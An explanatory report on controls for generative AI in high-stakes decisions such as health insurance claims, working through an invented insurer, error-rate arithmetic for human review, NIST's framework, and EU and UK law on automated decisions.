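# Controls on generative AI in high-stakes decisions, from choosing the use to monitoring it

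## The four stages and the controls that belong to them

Generative AI models produce text, images, code or other content. The ones organisations use in decisions are mainly large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. A hospital, bank, insurer or public agency can use one to summarise a file, recommend an outcome or decide a case outright. Controls are the tests, limits, human checks and measurements meant to keep the model's errors from harming people. They belong to four stages: use-case selection, when the organisation decides whether a model may do the task at all; validation, when it tests the system before release; deployment, when it puts the system into real use with limits; and monitoring, when it measures the system after deployment.

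A provider develops a model or AI system and supplies it to others, and a deployer uses it in its own work. A bank that buys access to an AI company's model is a deployer, and it usually cannot inspect the training data or the model's internals. Rai points out in *Taming generative AI* that most companies are in this position and concludes that their controls should start from how they use the model. The controls matter most for high-stakes decisions, meaning those that seriously affect a person's health, liberty, income, rights or access to services.

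### Why generative AI needs controls of its own

A conventional claims program applies rules that a programmer wrote, so it gives the same answer to the same file every time, and someone can trace a wrong answer to the faulty rule. A language model guarantees neither. It assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same file can produce an approval on one run and a refusal on the next. If a model refuses a borderline file eight times in ten, a tester who runs that file once has a one-in-five chance of seeing an approval and missing the problem, so validation needs repeated runs.

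The errors are also hard to spot. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, uses the term confabulation for false content that a model states with confidence, which most people call hallucination. The Generative AI Profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) treats confabulation as a natural result of the model's design, because the model imitates the statistical patterns of its training data and the same process produces true and false sentences in the same tone. A model can also make up the reasoning or citations that seem to support its answer. NIST gives the example of a confabulated summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. A well-written false summary gives the reader no sign that something is wrong, unlike a crashed program or an empty field.

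Uses also spread, because staff can put almost any question to a language model, whereas a claims program can only process claims. Rai describes tools that companies adopt for drafting and later use in personnel matters or compliance screening, sometimes without anyone deciding to make the change. Test results from the old task are then a poor guide to performance on the new one, and NIST suggests that organisations set up warning systems to detect use in a new domain.

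Finally, a provider can change a deployer's system by retraining, adjusting or retiring the underlying model, even if the deployer changes nothing. NIST advises deployers to address such changes in their vendor contracts, along with liability for incidents and the vendor's duty to report serious ones.

Risk does not depend on the technology alone, though. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, wrote a framework for its examiners mainly to address generative AI and AI agents, since its existing guidance on model risk covers other kinds of model. Yet the OCC tells examiners that a simple rule-based agent with power to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. It suggests classifying risk by the consequences of failure, the amount of agency handed over and the degree of human oversight. The framework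 is advice to examiners and sets no new expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to swap the terms.

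### An invented insurer

An invented case makes the choices easier to compare. A health insurer gets 10,000 treatment requests a month, in which doctors ask whether a patient's plan will pay for an operation, scan or drug. The insurer is considering using an outside provider's language model to read each request with the medical file and answer "approve" or "refuse". The model would refuse 2,000 requests and approve 8,000. It would be wrong on 400 requests (4%), meaning that a qualified reviewer with the full file and the policy terms would have given the other answer.

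The 4% error rate doesn't show how the 400 errors are split between refusals and approvals. If both kinds of decision are equally likely to be wrong, 80 of the refusals and 320 of the approvals are errors. If all the errors are refusals, one in five refused patients should have been approved, and the model is still 96% accurate. A wrongful refusal delays or denies care, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money, although an unnecessary operation can also injure a patient. An insurer that knows only the overall error rate therefore doesn't know how much harm the model would do to patients.

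### Who settles the case

Whether those 400 errors affect anyone depends on the model's authority. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. At the insurer, a prediction would be an estimate that the request falls outside the policy, and a recommendation would be a note advising a claims reviewer to refuse it. The decision would be the refusal, and execution would be sending the refusal letter and withholding payment. A model has sole decision authority when its output takes effect without a person judging the case first.

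People can be involved in three quite different ways, and the phrase "human oversight" covers all of them.

In case-by-case approval, often called "human in the loop", a person examines each output and can reject it before it takes effect. The insurer could apply this to all 10,000 requests or only to the 2,000 refusals. Reviewing only the refusals protects patients from wrongful denials if the reviewers catch them, but the approvals then take effect without human review.

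In live supervision, or "human on the loop", the outputs take effect unless the person watching steps in. Ten thousand requests a month come to about 480 per working day, or one a minute for eight hours. Nobody can read a medical file in a minute, so the supervisor has to rely on alerts, and the model alone decides every case that doesn't trigger one.

Review of totals happens after the decisions are made, when a manager looks at monthly counts. The manager can miss many errors this way. Suppose the model has sole decision authority, and a provider's update makes it refuse 100 requests that it used to approve correctly and approve 100 that it used to refuse correctly. Errors rise from 400 to 600, but refusals stay at 2,000, so the monthly counts look normal to the manager.

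Even case-by-case approval can become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. In practice, the model's output alone would then determine the outcome, although the organisation's records would show a human decision.

### What happens at each stage

Harm is easiest to prevent when choosing the use case, because the organisation has built nothing yet and has no investment to defend. It decides how much the model may do as well as whether to use it. The insurer could let the model summarise files, make recommendations, approve but never refuse, or do everything. Each option exposes different people to the same 4% error rate.

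Validation then checks whether the system is good enough for the authority it would be given. A safety evaluation is a repeatable test that scores the system on set cases against a stated standard. Red-teaming is a structured search for failures by people or models that try to provoke them. The insurer needs to choose its pass mark before it sees the results, because if it has already seen a 4% error rate, it will probably set the limit at 4% or higher. The test cases also need to resemble real requests, including messy scans and missing pages, and the insurer needs to split the results by type of answer and group of patient.

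Deployment adds protection around a model already known to be imperfect. A guardrail is a check or limit outside the model that blocks, changes or redirects its inputs, outputs or actions. For example, the insurer might use one to hold back any refusal that cites a policy clause missing from its database. Escalation passes a case to a person when a rule or check indicates that the model should not settle it. A staged release starts with a small share of requests, so that early errors reach few patients.

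Monitoring is needed to catch drift, a change over time in inputs, model behaviour or results that makes earlier tests a poor guide. For example, new drugs come on the market, doctors learn to word requests differently, and the provider updates the model. Rollback, the return to an earlier version or to the manual process, works only if the insurer still has that version or the claims reviewers to do the work manually.

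| Stage | Question to settle | Controls available | Record produced | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use-case selection | May a model do this task, and may it settle cases alone? | Banned uses; risk tiers; limits on authority; advice from domain experts and affected people | Approved purpose, permitted actions, accountable owner, highest tolerable error rate | An error could do serious harm that nobody would catch or reverse in time |
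| Validation | Does the system meet the standard on cases like the real ones? | Safety evaluations with repeated runs; red-teaming; testers from outside the development team | Test cases, model version, error rates by answer and group, signed go or no-go decision | Errors exceed the limit agreed beforehand, overall or for any one group |
| Deployment | Do the limits and the reviewers work under real conditions? | Guardrails; escalation; human review; staged release; manual fallback | Log of inputs, outputs, overrides, escalations and model version | Serious errors get past the guardrails, or reviewers cannot keep up with the cases |
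| Monitoring | Is the system still as good as it was in testing? | Fresh review of sampled cases; appeals; drift checks; notice of provider changes; rollback | Error rates over time, incidents, changes and the response to each | Errors pass the limit, or the deployer can no longer measure them |

The stages form a loop. A new model version sends the system back to validation, and a new use sends it back to use-case selection even if the software hasn't changed.

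Rai would object that a full framework like this suits firms that build their own systems, but that it becomes cumbersome or people quietly ignore it when the main risk is employees using outside tools. Rai prefers a few enforceable rules on which data must stay out of public tools, which tools staff may use, and checking outputs before use. That seems right for emails and first drafts. It is too little for the insurer, because an instruction to check outputs doesn't specify who checks 10,000 of them or what error rate would end the project.

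### The NIST Generative AI Profile

The best-known public catalogue of such controls in the United States is NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024. It applies the agency's general AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 to generative models. Both are voluntary and separate from an organisation's legal duties. Each organisation chooses the actions that fit its goals, resources and tolerance for risk.

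NIST lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Six directly affect decisions about individuals: confabulation; harmful bias or homogenisation; data privacy; information security; "human-AI configuration", which includes automation bias and over-reliance; and "value chain and component integration", which covers problems with outside components that nobody has properly vetted or can trace. The other six mainly concern what people might do with a model or its effects on the wider world: information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or abusive content; damage to the integrity of public information; intellectual property; and environmental impacts. Homogenisation deserves deployers' attention because, if many insurers rely on one model, a patient whom it wrongly refuses may meet the same error at the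 next company.

NIST groups its suggested actions under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. These are kinds of activity rather than steps in a sequence, so they match the four stages only roughly.

Map fits use-case selection. In it, the organisation documents the intended purpose, the setting, the users and the foreseeable misuse, with help from domain experts. Measure covers most of validation. The organisation tests performance in conditions similar to the real setting, documents the limits of what the tests can predict, and shows that the remaining risk is tolerable and that the system fails safely when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. Measure also covers part of monitoring, with real-world evaluation, a channel for appeals and a record of when people override the model. Manage spans deployment and monitoring, from staged release to incident response and switching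 a system off. Govern applies throughout. NIST assigns to it the minimum performance thresholds for a go or no-go decision, the plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk, the inventory of systems and model versions, and the fallback arrangements, which may include manual processing.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) turns the same functions into firmer advice, mainly for developers of large models. It recommends that each major go or no-go decision draw on a list of high-priority steps, including risk-tolerance thresholds, red-teaming and an estimate of the worst plausible harm. It also repeats the stopping rule from NIST's 2023 framework, under which work should stop safely when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present. That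 rule comes late for the insurer, because patients have already gone without treatment by the time severe harm is happening. A deployer therefore needs a numerical limit that requires it to stop earlier. NIST tells organisations to set thresholds but does not specify the numbers.

The profile has other gaps for this purpose. Its working group concentrated on governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where content came from), and many of the actions are about provenance. Even its advice on recording human overrides includes checking whether they relate to provenance, whereas an insurer would rather know whether its reviewers were right to overrule the model. NIST also covered only risks for which there was evidence in 2024, and called the science of measuring AI generally immature.

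NIST has begun to revise the parent framework. In mid-2026 its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page described the 2023 version as under revision and still listed the July 2024 profile. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for comment. The draft's diagram still includes govern, map, measure and manage. The announcement concerns the parent framework, so the July 2024 profile is still the one to consult.

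### What different kinds of evidence can show

Controls that seem sensible may not work, and several kinds of evidence bear on whether they do. Theory can show which assumptions would justify letting a model decide alone, but not whether they hold in a given office. Legal texts establish what organisations must do, which may differ from what they do. Tests measure failure rates on chosen cases. Experiments can isolate how a model's advice affects the people who review it, usually in simplified tasks. Field trials measure results in real work, but only at a few sites. Monitoring data cover live use, but only as far as someone has logged it. Surveys and interviews record what organisations report about themselves. Case reports can prove that a failure is possible and explain how it happened, but they don't show how often it happens.

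## The theoretical case for and against letting a model decide alone

An organisation choosing a use case has no results of its own yet, so it has to reason about what would happen if the model decided cases alone. The arguments for keeping a person involved mostly concern things that an overall error rate leaves out. The arguments against involving one start from the fact that people are slow, expensive and often wrong themselves.

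### Reasons to restrict the model

A model tends to repeat the same mistake in every file that triggers it. Suppose 200 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly requests depend on one policy clause, and the correct reading favours the patient. If one of twenty claims reviewers misreads the clause, that reviewer will wrongly refuse about ten patients, and a patient who applies again will probably reach someone who reads it correctly. If the model misreads it, it could refuse all 200, and applying again won't help much.

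*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general version of this argument from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex operations. It argues that autonomy brings speed and scale but also makes small errors and rare failures more harmful, so average performance is a weak guide when the stakes are high. The paper's example is a Waymo recall, disclosed in December 2025, over a software fault that could make the company's self-driving cars pass stopped school buses.

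Repetition can also make errors easier to correct. Once the insurer finds the misread clause, it can search for all 200 files and reverse the refusals together, whereas twenty people's scattered mistakes leave no common pattern to search for. Repeated errors are therefore most dangerous when nobody is looking for them or when they do harm before anyone finds them.

A model may also decide wrongly because the file is incomplete. If an insurer requires six weeks of physiotherapy before spinal surgery, a model could apply that policy correctly to the file and still wrongly refuse a patient whose physiotherapy records never arrived. A human reviewer can phone the surgeon. A model could also request the records if the insurer let it, so this objection weakens as systems gain the ability to ask questions, though the model would still have to notice that something was missing.

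Accountability is also harder when a model decides alone. A manager can ask a reviewer for reasons, retrain that person or move them to other work. A model can generate reasons on request, but they may be made up. Dai and colleagues add that when a black-box model gets worse, it is often unclear whether the data or prompts have changed, the model is breaking a rule unnoticed, or it has encountered a situation absent from its training. The insurer remains responsible as a company, but there may be no employee who knows enough about a particular refusal to defend or correct it.

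The patient may also have a claim to be heard, whatever the model's accuracy. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the system, when it matters just as much whether the person subject to the decision can still understand it, question it and help reshape it. Ji is mainly concerned with life choices such as careers, but the point also applies to insurance. A patient who is told by letter to complete six weeks of physiotherapy learns how to get a different answer, but is given no way to argue that the rule makes no sense for someone who can't walk.

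Finally, some harm is permanent. The insurer may be able to reclaim a mistaken payment, but an appeal can't undo a tumour's growth during a two-month delay. Dai and colleagues conclude that "almost always safe" is not safe enough in such settings. But human reviewers would fail that standard too, so the standard alone can't determine who should decide.

### Reasons to let it decide

Human review takes time, and waiting can harm patients as much as a refusal does. At 15 minutes a file, reviewing 10,000 requests a month takes 2,500 hours, the work of about 16 full-time reviewers. An insurer with eight reviewers would fall behind by nearly 5,000 requests every month, and most of the patients waiting would be entitled to treatment.

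Banning the model also preserves the errors people already make. Reviewers get tired, misread files and disagree with one another. If the insurer's reviewers, working unaided, get 6% of requests wrong, a ban would result in 600 errors a month instead of the model's 400. The insurer can know this only if it measures its manual process against the same standard as the model.

Bias is a similar case. A model can treat one group of patients worse than another, and it would do so across the whole caseload. But its bias is easier to measure than a person's, although measuring it doesn't remove it. The insurer can give the model the same file hundreds of times, changing only the patient's sex or surname, and compare the answers. A person given the same test would recognise the file.

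The most direct challenge to human review comes from models that outperform the people who would check them. A prominent example is Microsoft's study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), software that takes a language model through a diagnosis step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The panel ranks the three most likely conditions, chooses tests to distinguish them, argues against the leading diagnosis, vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, and checks its own work for consistency.

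Nori and colleagues tested the system by turning 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and gives one final diagnosis. Another language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only when asked for it. If the original case doesn't mention a test, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test wasn't relevant. A grading model, the Judge, scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct because treatment would be largely the same. Physicians who examined 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

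EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that in the 2026 results, MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of these complex cases. A version tuned to save money scored 81%. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

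These gaps are large, but they come from simulations, in which patients don't misremember their symptoms or get worse while they wait for a scan. Microsoft also compared the system with individual physicians, whereas a hospital could send a baffling case to a team of specialists. Physicians gained 14 points from reference works, so the size of the gap depends on the help they get. The study didn't measure treatment or patient outcomes. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reported that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test how well the system triages people in emergency waiting rooms.

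Results on other medical tasks should be read with similar care. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a Mass General Brigham study of 21 general-purpose models, including GPT-5, on 29 standardised cases. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at differential diagnosis, listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Newer models have since replaced those, but the distinction still matters because doctors use that list to choose the first tests and treatments. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to the publicity for another study in *Science* because the model had offered second opinions and had not made emergency room decisions in real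 time.

The MAI-DxO study also compared the system alone with doctors alone, so it can't show how well a doctor would check the system's answers. But if the doctors in the study had substituted their own diagnosis whenever they disagreed with MAI-DxO, accuracy on the complex cases would have fallen from 83% to 36%.

### The errors left after human review

Whether review helps depends on three rates. Let e be the share of outputs that the model gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects (the catch rate), and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The reviewer misses some of the model's errors, which leaves e(1 − c). The reviewer also spoils some of the correct outputs, which adds (1 − e)w. Together:

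error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review reduces errors only if this total is less than e, which happens when ce is greater than (1 − e)w. Review breaks even when the catch rate, c, equals (1 − e)w / e.

At the insurer, e is 4%, so the model makes 400 errors and gets 9,600 requests right. Suppose w is 1%. The reviewers then turn 96 correct answers into wrong ones. If they catch 60% of the model's errors, 160 remain, for a total of 256 wrong answers. If they catch only 20%, 320 remain and the total is 416, which is worse than the 400 without review. They break even at 24%, because they then correct as many errors as they create.

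Review gets harder to justify as the model improves. With w still at 1%, the reviewer needs to catch only 9% of errors if the model errs on 10% of requests, but 99% if it errs on 1%. Below an error rate of about 1%, even a reviewer who catches every error does more harm than good, because they wrongly overturn more correct answers than there are errors to catch.

The two reviewer rates also tend to move together, since a more suspicious reviewer overturns more right outputs as well as more wrong ones. A reviewer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones overturns both at the same rate, and so adds more errors than they fix if the model is right more than half the time. Catch rates vary with the task and the reviewer, as later experiments show, so the 60% and 20% here are only illustrations. Errors are harder to correct in diagnosis, because a doctor who spots a wrong diagnosis still has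 to find the right one, while a claims reviewer who spots a wrong refusal already knows the right answer.

Review can reduce errors and still be a poor use of people's time. With a 60% catch rate, the insurer spends 2,500 hours to avoid 144 errors, or about 17 hours for each. Suppose a rule could pick out 1,000 doubtful requests containing half of the model's 400 errors. Reviewers who caught and introduced errors at the same rates as before would correct 120 of those errors and create eight. The total would fall to 288, for a tenth of the work. This works only if the rule finds the doubtful cases, which is hard when a model states its confabulations with confidence.

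### When a wrongful refusal counts for more

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that the insurer decides a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful approval, with the same split as before of 80 wrongful refusals and 320 wrongful approvals. The table compares three arrangements, with a catch rate of 60% and w at 1%.

| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | Total errors | Weighted harm |
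|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80 | 320 | 400 | 1,120 |
| People review every request | 109 | 147 | 256 | 1,235 |
| People review refusals only | 32 | 339 | 371 | 659 |

Reviewing every decision cuts the number of errors by more than a third but increases the harm. Most of the model's answers are correct approvals, and reviewers who overturn 1% of them create 77 new wrongful refusals while preventing only 48. Reviewing only the refusals leaves more errors in total but does far less harm and takes a fifth of the work.

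The result depends on the weight given to a wrongful refusal, which is a value judgement. Full review does more harm than the model alone only if a wrongful refusal counts more than six times as much as a wrongful approval. The result also depends on how the model's errors are split between the two. If all 400 errors were wrongful refusals, full review would reduce the weighted harm from 4,000 to 2,416, but reviewing only refusals would reduce it further, to 1,616.

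### Green's critique of human oversight policies

Many policies require human review without requiring data on what share of errors the reviewers catch. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He found that evidence suggests people can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial systems without fixing them. Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an opinion piece in which Green warns against treating even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to AI harm. Ford School's *In the Media* (2025) records his practical explanation for the failures, which is that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

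A flawed system could gain the insurer's approval this way. Suppose the insurer will tolerate at most 300 errors a month. The model alone makes 400, so it fails. Someone then proposes human review and assumes that reviewers will catch 60% of the model's errors, which brings the expected total down to 256, and the project goes ahead. If they really catch only 20%, patients and the insurer face 416 errors, more than with the model alone, which the insurer rejected. The insurer's records show a human decision in every case, so the blame is likely to fall on the reviewers.

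Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, raises a similar doubt about current American policy. Human review has become the default safeguard in the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and in new state legislation, but Spatola questions whether a person reading the output is enough to preserve accountability.

One reply to Green is that poor oversight can improve. Reviewers might catch more errors if they had fewer files, more time and better screens, and some researchers have designed interfaces that make people think before they accept a model's advice. That is a reason to test oversight before relying on it, and Green proposes something similar. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both for public review before adopting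 the algorithm.

Defenders of oversight can also say that a weak check is better than none. The formula shows that this is sometimes false, but it covers only errors. A reviewer can also listen to a patient, notice that a clause produces absurd results, or refuse to go along with a bad policy. These benefits require time and authority, and a reviewer with a minute per file has neither.

A harder objection is that any safeguard can make a bad system look respectable. An audit or a public hearing can become a formality just as human review can, so Green's alternative carries some of the same risk. But it at least requires evidence before anyone relies on the safeguard.

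Green's argument is strongest on the burden of proof. An organisation that justifies a model by pointing to its reviewers should have to show what share of the model's errors they catch and how often they overturn correct answers. The argument doesn't imply that the model should run alone. If reviewers can't catch enough errors, the organisation can either remove the reviewers or not use the model, depending on how the model compares with the manual process.

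### Four grants of authority

An organisation has more options than a ban or full automation, though the law may already rule some of them out.

| Grant | What takes effect without a person | At the insurer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Nothing | Reviewers handle all requests unaided | Existing errors and delays continue |
| Advice only | Nothing | The model recommends an answer and a reviewer decides | Reviewers may accept the advice out of habit |
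| One-sided authority | Only the answers that do less harm when wrong | The model approves, and every possible refusal goes to a reviewer | Wrongful approvals go unseen |
| Full authority within a narrow range | Every answer inside the range | The model settles a short list of simple requests and escalates the rest | Unusual cases can look routine |

Under advice only, the model only makes what Darapaneni and colleagues call a recommendation, and the residual-error formula applies to every case. One-sided authority corresponds to the last row of the weighted table. Under this arrangement, reviewers see only the files that the model wouldn't approve, so they may take a file's arrival as evidence against the patient. To counter this, the insurer could mix in some files that the model would have approved and hide the model's answers. Which error is less harmful also depends on the task. For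 a strong opioid, a wrongful approval may be more dangerous than a wrongful denial.

Giving a model full authority over a narrow range of cases suits tasks where the organisation can write down in advance which cases qualify, as Utah's AI prescribing pilots do with limited lists of drugs. The insurer might let the model both approve and refuse requests for replacement hearing-aid batteries, because a wrong refusal would mean a few days' delay and a phone call for the patient.

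Five tests help to choose among the grants. Severity and reversibility come first because they determine how much a mistake matters. If one wrong answer could kill or permanently disable someone before anybody noticed, the model should not give that answer alone unless there is strong evidence that people do worse. Under this rule, the insurer could not let the model refuse cancer treatment on its own, but could let it approve a routine scan.

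Limiting a model to advice is a real safeguard only when a reviewer can easily check the advice. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that a policy clause exists, but judging whether an operation is medically necessary may take as long as deciding the case from scratch. If checking is that hard, the insurer should either pay for the reviewer's time or not use the model for that question.

The model's measured error must then justify letting it decide alone. The insurer should compare the model with its manual process on the validation results for the range where the model would have authority, because an average across all requests could hide a high error rate there.

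A right to appeal can make it acceptable to let a model decide more on its own, but only if patients use that right in time. If a quarter of the 80 wrongly refused patients appeal and all of them win, 60 still go without the treatment. Those who don't appeal may be the sickest, or may not know that they can. The appeal also has to go to a person who can overturn the refusal, since running the same model again could repeat the mistake.

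A system's autonomy can change as evidence comes in. Dai and colleagues would widen it only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance and a named person to whom problems are reported. At the insurer, the signal could be the share of sampled approvals that a reviewer would have refused. If that share exceeded 5%, the head of claims would return approvals to the manual process.

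## What laws, regulators and model providers forbid

The law may rule out some of the four grants before the insurer tests anything. California bars software from refusing treatment as medically unnecessary, and EU data protection law bars significant decisions made by software alone unless an exception applies. Model providers add conditions in the terms that deployers accept. None of these laws or terms specifies what share of errors human reviewers must catch.

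### Decisions by software alone in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018 to any public or private organisation that decides how to use personal data. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it covers decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects or significantly affect the person.

Such a decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In each case, the person must have safeguards. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, these include the rights to have a human step in, to put their side and to contest the result. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a contract alone isn't enough.

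Two court rulings have made it harder for an organisation to avoid the article by putting a person at the end of the process and arguing that the decision no longer rests "solely" on software.

One case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit information agency, which calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving SCHUFA's score. OQ asked for details of the data behind the score, but SCHUFA disclosed only the score and a general outline of its method. It argued that the lenders made the decisions and that it only informed them.

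On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, keep or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's last step counted as a decision, the credit agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

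The duty to comply now falls on the scoring agency as well as the lender, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, this means it applies even if nobody invokes it.

The ruling sets no numerical threshold for "strongly", and agreement rates alone can't provide one. Suppose the insurer's model recommends 2,000 refusals, of which 80 are wrong. Perfect reviewers would uphold 1,920 of them, or 96%, so a high agreement rate may simply mean the model is usually right. But if reviewers uphold 1,990, they have missed at least 70 wrong refusals, and the insurer would find it hard to argue that its reviewers made the decisions.

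In the other ruling, on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human reviews of its software's fraud findings were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in a passage quoted by Turner, a barrister. This reversed the lower court on that point. Uber had accused several drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts, which cost them much of their income. It argued that its staff had reviewed the software's findings. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the drivers had no personal contact with Uber, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that the company called the deactivations final. The judges also refused to let Uber rely on trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining its decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

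For a review to count under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Time records would reveal if the insurer's reviewers did less. Reading 2,000 proposed refusals a month at 15 minutes each takes 500 hours, while clicking through them at a minute each takes about 33.

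Explaining decisions is another difficulty with language models. In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A reason that the model makes up afterwards wouldn't meet that standard, however plausible it sounds.

### Changes to Article 22 in the EU and the UK

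The EU had not amended Article 22 of the GDPR by summer 2026, as far as published sources show. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article's prohibition as a list of permitted cases, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would also let a company use the contract exception even when a person could have taken the same decision. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that lawmakers split off the package's AI Act changes and passed them first. The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation when those changes took effect in late July 2026.

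The UK has already loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A company can now let software alone make most significant decisions if it tells the people affected about the decision and lets them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. A UK lender that uses only ordinary financial data no longer needs to show that automation is necessary for the contract.

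British law is now more explicit about token human review, though. A decision counts as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations on what is meaningful. The old restrictions also still largely apply to sensitive data, so a health insurer, which relies on medical files, gains far less from the reform than a lender does.

### The EU AI Act

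The GDPR's rules depend on the decision being made, whereas the EU AI Act's depend on the system's purpose. The Act imposes duties on "high-risk" uses even when a person takes the final decision. Annex III lists these uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and essential services. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Human involvement is one of the duties that apply once a system is on the list.

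Article 14 binds providers. The European Commission's *Article 14* shows that they must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and spot when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The article requires a specific number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify each match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work.

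The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, and tell people that they are subject to the system's use. A deployer with reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or rights must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law.

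Under Article 25, a deployer that adapts a general-purpose AI system to a listed use becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. An organisation that buys access to a language model and builds a credit-scoring tool on it may therefore have to meet the design duties in Article 14 as well as the deployer's duties in Article 26.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the provision on over-reliance, arguing that the law puts most of the burden on providers, does too little about design and context as causes of automation bias, and will be hard to enforce. A training slide could make reviewers aware of the bias without changing how many errors they let through.

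#### Which insurance decisions are on the list

Annex III treats closely related health decisions differently. Point 5, as reprinted in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and healthcare. It also covers systems for credit scoring, ranking emergency calls, and "risk assessment and pricing" in life and health insurance.

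The European Commission's *Essential Services* places health insurance claims management outside the category of risk assessment and pricing, because such a system determines whether a claim is valid under the policy or how much to pay. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* interprets the draft guidelines the same way. A private insurer's model would be high-risk if it set a patient's premium, but probably not if it refused to cover the patient's operation. If the insurer ran a public health scheme for a government, the same refusal would fall under the rule on public benefits.

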